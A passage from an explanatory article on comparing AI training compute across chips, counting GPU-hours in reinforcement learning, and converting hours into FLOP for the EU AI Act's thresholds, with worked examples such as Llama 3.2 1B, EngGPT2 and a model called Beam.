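The B300 is the GPU inside the GB300, which pairs it with an Nvidia CPU. Nvidia slowed down the H20 for export to China. DeepSeek reports that 432 TFLOP/s is 43.73% of the H800's BF16 peak. This implies a peak of 988 TFLOP/s and confirms that the H800 matches the H100 in this format.

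The two approaches agree for most of these chips because their 8-bit peak is twice their 16-bit peak. The V100's value is half as large under the 8-bit rule, which compares its 16-bit peak with the H100's 8-bit peak.

Using FP4 can give a very different ratio. The H100 has no FP4 mode, but dividing the B300's dense FP4 peak of about 13,500 TFLOP/s by the H100's FP8 peak would make one B300 worth 6.8 H100s. The think tank IFP also describes the newer generation's per-chip lead in FP4 as substantial. That extra speed did not help Beam's pre-training, which ran mostly in BF16.

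Figures "with sparsity" cause similar errors when only one of the two peaks in the ratio assumes sparsity. The B300's BF16 peak with sparsity is 4,500 TFLOP/s, and dividing that by the H100's dense peak of 989 makes a B300 worth 4.5 H100s instead of 2.3. Halving a sparse figure doesn't always give the dense one. The B300's FP4 peak, for example, is only a third higher with sparsity than without.

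For other makers' chips, the ratio can rest on uncertain specifications. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) found 16-bit ratings from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s for different versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B. They found no published 8-bit rating for the newer 910C, so they assumed it was about twice the chip's 16-bit rating.

Even with the right specifications, H100-equivalents measure what chips could do at their peak, not how much work they did. By BF16 peak, the capacity Reflection used to pre-train Beam was equal to about 7.3 million H100-hours. An H100 running at 40% utilization would have performed the same operations in about 2.3 million hours.

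The choice affects how Beam compares with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million H100-hours. The 7.3 million figure would make Beam's compute look like about a quarter of Llama's, but Beam used less than a tenth as many operations.

### What counts as one accelerator

A more basic problem in comparing hours across chipmakers is that they don't agree on what counts as one accelerator. Google's TPU v3 has two cores per chip, and Google's cloud service names machines by their number of cores, so a "v3-8" has eight cores but only four chips. AMD's MI250X has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, and software treats each die as its own GPU, so a cluster's logs can show twice as many GPU-hours as you would get by counting packages. An estimate of operations based on those logs is still correct if it uses the peak performance of a single die, but using the whole package's peak doubles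 it.

Nvidia's B300 also has two dies. Nvidia sells the package as one GPU, and Reflection counts it that way. If each die counted as a GPU, Beam's pre-training would have taken 6.5 million GPU-hours. Nvidia has counted both ways. In 2025 it announced a future rack as the NVL144, after its 144 dies, but in 2026 it called the rack NVL72, after its 72 packages.

### GPU-hours in reinforcement learning

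Beam's reinforcement learning took about twice as many GPU-hours as its pre-training. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, which is roughly 7 million GPU-hours. The true total may be somewhat lower, because 10,500 was the largest configuration and Reflection changed the allocation during the run.

In this stage the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Most of the GPUs generate attempts, while a minority update the model. Beam used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs to generate attempts for each one that updated the model. At full size, 8,576 GPUs generated attempts and 1,920 updated the model. These add up to the total of roughly 10,500, which apparently leaves out the GPUs that ran a separate "judge" model to review some of the solutions.

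When generating text, a model normally produces one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of each step reading parameters from memory. Reflection notes that this leaves most of the GPU's computing power idle.

A developer can still report the hours easily, by multiplying the number of chips by the time. Counting the operations takes much more bookkeeping:

- The usual factor of 6 applies only to tokens the model trains on, because generating a token takes just a forward pass.
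- The model also has to read its instructions and the output of its tools. For much of Beam's run, it processed more new input tokens than it generated.
- When Reflection updated the model partway through an attempt, the system had to process the earlier text again with the new parameters.
- Some attempts never reached training because of hardware failures.

Without token counts, the hours give only a rough estimate of the number of operations. Denain and Wu's two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning together run from 1% to 20%. At those rates, Beam's 7 million hours amount to between 5.7 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or from a sixth to more than three times the pre-training compute.

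The number of attempts suggests that the true figure is toward the lower end. Reflection generated more than 100 million of them. At 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token (2 to process it and 6 to train on it), the attempts would need to have averaged about 180,000 tokens to match the operations used in pre-training. The recorded coding sessions that Reflection used to test Beam's speed had inputs of 80,000–100,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning may well have taken most of Beam's GPU-hours but less than half of its operations.

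Some researchers use GPU-hours as their measure of compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to study how a model's success rate R grows with training. They fitted this curve, where C is the number of GPU-hours:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

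R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling the model approaches, C_mid is the number of hours needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to its first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the success rate leveled off near 0.65.

GPU-hours work well here because the hardware stays the same. A standard run used 80 GPUs, 64 for generation and 16 for training. If each GPU-hour yields the same number of operations, converting C to FLOP would rescale C_mid and leave A and B unchanged.

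Hours also capture improvements that an operation count would miss. Khatri and colleagues found that the model reached its ceiling sooner when the generating GPUs kept working during updates, because the chips spent less time idle. That gain would mostly disappear if compute were measured in FLOP. But a team with H100s can't tell from a C_mid in GB200-hours how long its own run would take.

Khatri and colleagues also compare hours across stages of training. They write that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, used 100,000 H800-hours for reinforcement learning, "3.75% of its pre-training compute". That percentage is a share of chip time, calculated by dividing 100,000 by DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million pre-training hours. If reinforcement learning ran at 10% utilization and pre-training at 35%, reinforcement learning would have used only 1.1% as many operations as pre-training.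 Beam's reinforcement learning took about 220% as many hours as its pre-training.

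## Converting hours into FLOP for the EU's legal thresholds

Under the European Union's AI Act, training compute helps decide which rules apply to a model. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

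The Act gives no figure for when a model becomes general-purpose, so the European Commission set one in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions, such as a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which does not qualify, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, which does.

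The draft threshold was 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's commentary *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it after dropping several example models that universities and nonprofits had trained purely for research. A year later, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

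At 40% utilization, it takes about 70,000 H100-hours to reach 10²³ FLOP and 7 million to reach 10²⁵.

### What the Commission counts

Providers may use either an operation count or the hardware-time method, which the Commission writes as:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak FLOP/s and U the average utilization. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The Commission calls U "GPU utilisation" but does not define it further. Interpreting U as MFU fits the other rules best, because they do not require providers to count recomputed activations.

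Like Epoch AI, the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the number format.

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives these examples:

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Experiments that only teach the researchers something, including failed ones |
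| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Training a larger "parent" model that this one learns from |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Evaluations and safety testing |
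| | Recomputing activations to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The narrower rule for the 10²³ threshold covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so the compute for discarded samples apparently doesn't count there.

A cluster's total GPU-hours can include everything in both columns. A provider who starts from that total has to subtract the hours spent on experiments and evaluations, or the FLOP estimate will be too high.

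The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgment. If a provider knows the hours exactly and assumes 40% utilization, the true rate must lie between 28% and 52%. This range is close to Epoch AI's usual 30–50%, so the standard assumption is good enough for a well-tuned run. The same assumption would put the estimate far outside the margin for Beam's pre-training, which averaged 13% utilization.

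Hours can also show that a model stayed below a threshold, without any assumption about utilization. Even at its BF16 peak, an H100 needs 28,000 hours to perform 10²³ FLOP and 2.8 million to perform 10²⁵. In FP8, the limits are half as high. DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million H800-hours fall just under the BF16 limit for 10²⁵, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, so the hours alone don't show that the model stayed below the threshold. The operation count does show this, because pre-training took only about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

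### Model H and Llama 3.2 1B

To justify the 10²³ threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. It used operation counts for six of them and the hardware-time method for Models B and H. Model H, a language model with one billion parameters, took 370,000 H100-hours, and the Commission assumed 50% utilization:

370,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

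The Commission gives the result as 6.5 × 10²³, the highest of the eight.

Model H is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta released in September 2024. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, lists the same 370,000 hours on the same 80-gigabyte version of the H100. It also gives the model's exact size, 1.23 billion parameters, and up to 9 trillion training tokens, which allows an operation count:

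6 × 1.23 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² = 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure and puts the model below the threshold rather than above it. It would also make Model H the lowest of the eight instead of the highest. If the operation count is right, the chips averaged 5% of their peak.

The 370,000 GPU-hours for Llama 3.2 1B don't seem to include the time spent running larger models for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Meta trained the 1B model to match the scores that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gave to possible next tokens, but it lists the time spent generating those scores separately, as 86,000 GPU-hours for the whole Llama 3.2 family. Distillation would otherwise be a plausible explanation for the hour count, because running even the 8B model on a token takes about 16 billion FLOP, twice as many as training the 1B model on it.

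Llama 3.2 3B, the next model up, is a better clue. It has 2.6 times as many parameters but took only 24% more GPU-hours (460,000). If both models trained on 9 trillion tokens, the larger one needed 1.07 × 10²³ more FLOP and took 90,000 more hours, which implies a normal 33% utilization for the extra work. If so, roughly 310,000 of the smaller model's 370,000 hours went to something that did not depend on its size.

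Meta doesn't explain what that was. The chips may have spent much of their time waiting for the larger models' scores, which take up far more space than the text itself. Meta also made the models by pruning, or removing parameters from a larger model, and may have included some work on the unpruned version. Two models are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

Llama 3.2 1B could still exceed 10²³ FLOP if the compute used to generate scores counts. At 40% utilization, the 86,000 hours of score generation amount to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and adding half of that to the operation count gives 1.3 × 10²³. The Commission excludes the training of a parent model, but its list does not specifically cover running one to produce scores. If the pruned parameters came from Llama 3.1 8B, the model also inherits compute from that model's training on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³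 FLOP. The Commission counts such inherited compute toward the 10²⁵ threshold, but it is unclear whether the narrower rule for 10²³ includes it.

The error hardly weakens the case for the threshold, because the other seven models range from 7.5 × 10²² to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Whether Model B, an image generator, exceeds the threshold depends on its utilization. Its 200,000 A100-hours give 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at the assumed 50% but less than 10²³ below 46%.

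### EngGPT2

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports the utilization that the Italian company Engineering Group measured for most phases of training its language model. The company used A100s to train EngGPT2, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, on 2.5 trillion tokens. The table compares the company's estimates with what the Commission's 50% assumption would give. The paper describes post-training utilization only as "well below 10%", so the 8% comes from dividing the paper's FLOP figure by the chips' peak.

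| Phase | A100-hours | Utilization | FLOP | FLOP at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Long-context training | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 6.7 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | 8% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 253,000 | 20% | 5.7 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²³ |

Mid-training, in which the model trained on reasoning with a smaller, carefully chosen dataset, ran slowly because of extra processing that depended on the data. Post-training was slow because the model had to generate text and the chips often had to wait for one another. These two phases barely affect the total, since pre-training made up 97% of the operations.

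Whether the model exceeds 10²³ FLOP depends on the utilization assumed. Any figure above 38%, including the 40% that outsiders often assume, would put pre-training alone over the threshold. The run reached only 31% even in its best stretches.

An operation count supports the lower figure. With 3 billion active parameters, it gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth below the developer's total and within the Commission's 30% margin. Mistakenly using all 16 billion parameters would give 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The mistake is easy to make because the only ready-made formula in the guidelines, which the Commission offers only for dense models, multiplies by the total number of parameters.

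Ciarfaglia and colleagues nevertheless class EngGPT2 as general-purpose. They compare its total compute with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but not with the 10²³ one. The classification may still be right, because the Commission allows versatile models below 10²³ FLOP to count as general-purpose, and EngGPT2 can write code, solve maths problems and hold conversations in two languages.

### Which method regulators should prefer

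The Commission leaves the choice of method to providers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends the hardware-time method as the main one for regulation. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

Estimates from the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, across 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. Two estimates can both be within 30% of the truth only if they differ by less than a factor of about 1.9. The average difference is below that limit, but a difference one standard deviation above average, about 2.1, exceeds it. The gap may be wider for other models, since developers who publish this much detail probably keep better records than most.

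Erben and colleagues chose the hardware-time method mainly because it is simple, works for any training technique, and lets developers keep their model designs and data secret. Outsiders can also check part of the result, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long.

When the same chips do several jobs at once, the logs this method relies on don't show how much compute each job used. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding particular techniques from the legal definition, but the Commission excludes several. Some exclusions are easy to apply. For example, using MFU already leaves out recomputation. Others may require a developer to run the excluded work on separate chips.

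Epoch AI's preference for operation counts conflicts with this advice less than it seems to. Epoch mostly estimates compute from outside and has to guess utilization, which a developer reporting to a regulator can measure. Jaime Sevilla co-wrote both the Joint Research Centre study and Epoch's 2022 guide.

But a measured MFU still depends on the developer's operation count, and the regulator sees only the percentage. For Model H, that percentage may have been wrong by a factor of ten, and checking the chips and hours with a cloud company would not reveal such an error. The simple operation count has much smaller errors in ordinary pre-training. Erben and colleagues found that it was only 6% below a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch's preference is therefore the better rule for pre-training, and the hours are most useful as an upper limit and a check.

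Erben and colleagues also want developers to report both estimates and investigate any large gap between them. To get a single figure, they recommend the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in an annex. For Model H these give 2.1 × 10²³ and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Both are over the threshold, but neither is a good estimate if the gap comes from a wrong utilization rate. Investigating the gap would be more useful than averaging the two estimates.

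### Beam and the 10²⁵ threshold

Operation counts are harder to make for reinforcement learning, and for Beam this stage determines how close the model comes to 10²⁵ FLOP. Pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴. The roughly 7 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning would yield 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the GB300's BF16 peak, so the utilization needed to reach the threshold is:

(10²⁵ − 3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (5.7 × 10²⁵) = 12%

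Beam's total passed 10²⁵ FLOP if average utilization exceeded about 12%. This calculation is not a legal finding. It uses approximate hours and assumes that generating attempts counts as training compute. It also leaves out Beam's other training stages, and including them would lower the 12% slightly.

The Commission doesn't specifically discuss attempts in reinforcement learning, but its rule on private synthetic data, including discarded samples, suggests that they count. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, over 500 times as many as training on it. They would count the FLOP for both because the moves depended on what the model had learned so far, and the same is true of Beam's attempts.

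If only the updates counted, Beam would almost certainly be below the threshold. To reach it, the 1,920 GPUs that updated the model would have had to average 64% utilization for four weeks, three times the 21% of normal pre-training.

If the attempts do count, the total is less certain but probably still below 10²⁵ FLOP. At the 8% utilization of EngGPT2's post-training, Beam's total would be 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put the threshold within the Commission's 30% margin. Counting tokens suggests a lower figure. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, 100 million attempts would have to average about 360,000 tokens each to bring the total to 10²⁵. If they averaged 100,000 tokens, the total would be 5.2 × 10²⁴.

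Reflection assessed Beam for systemic risks and rated it "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. This rating means that the model does not materially increase the threat compared with similar open models.

The threshold may change. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP because they think the current one captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reports that a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Beam's pre-training and reinforcement learning together would be below a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold even if every chip had run at its BF16 peak throughout.
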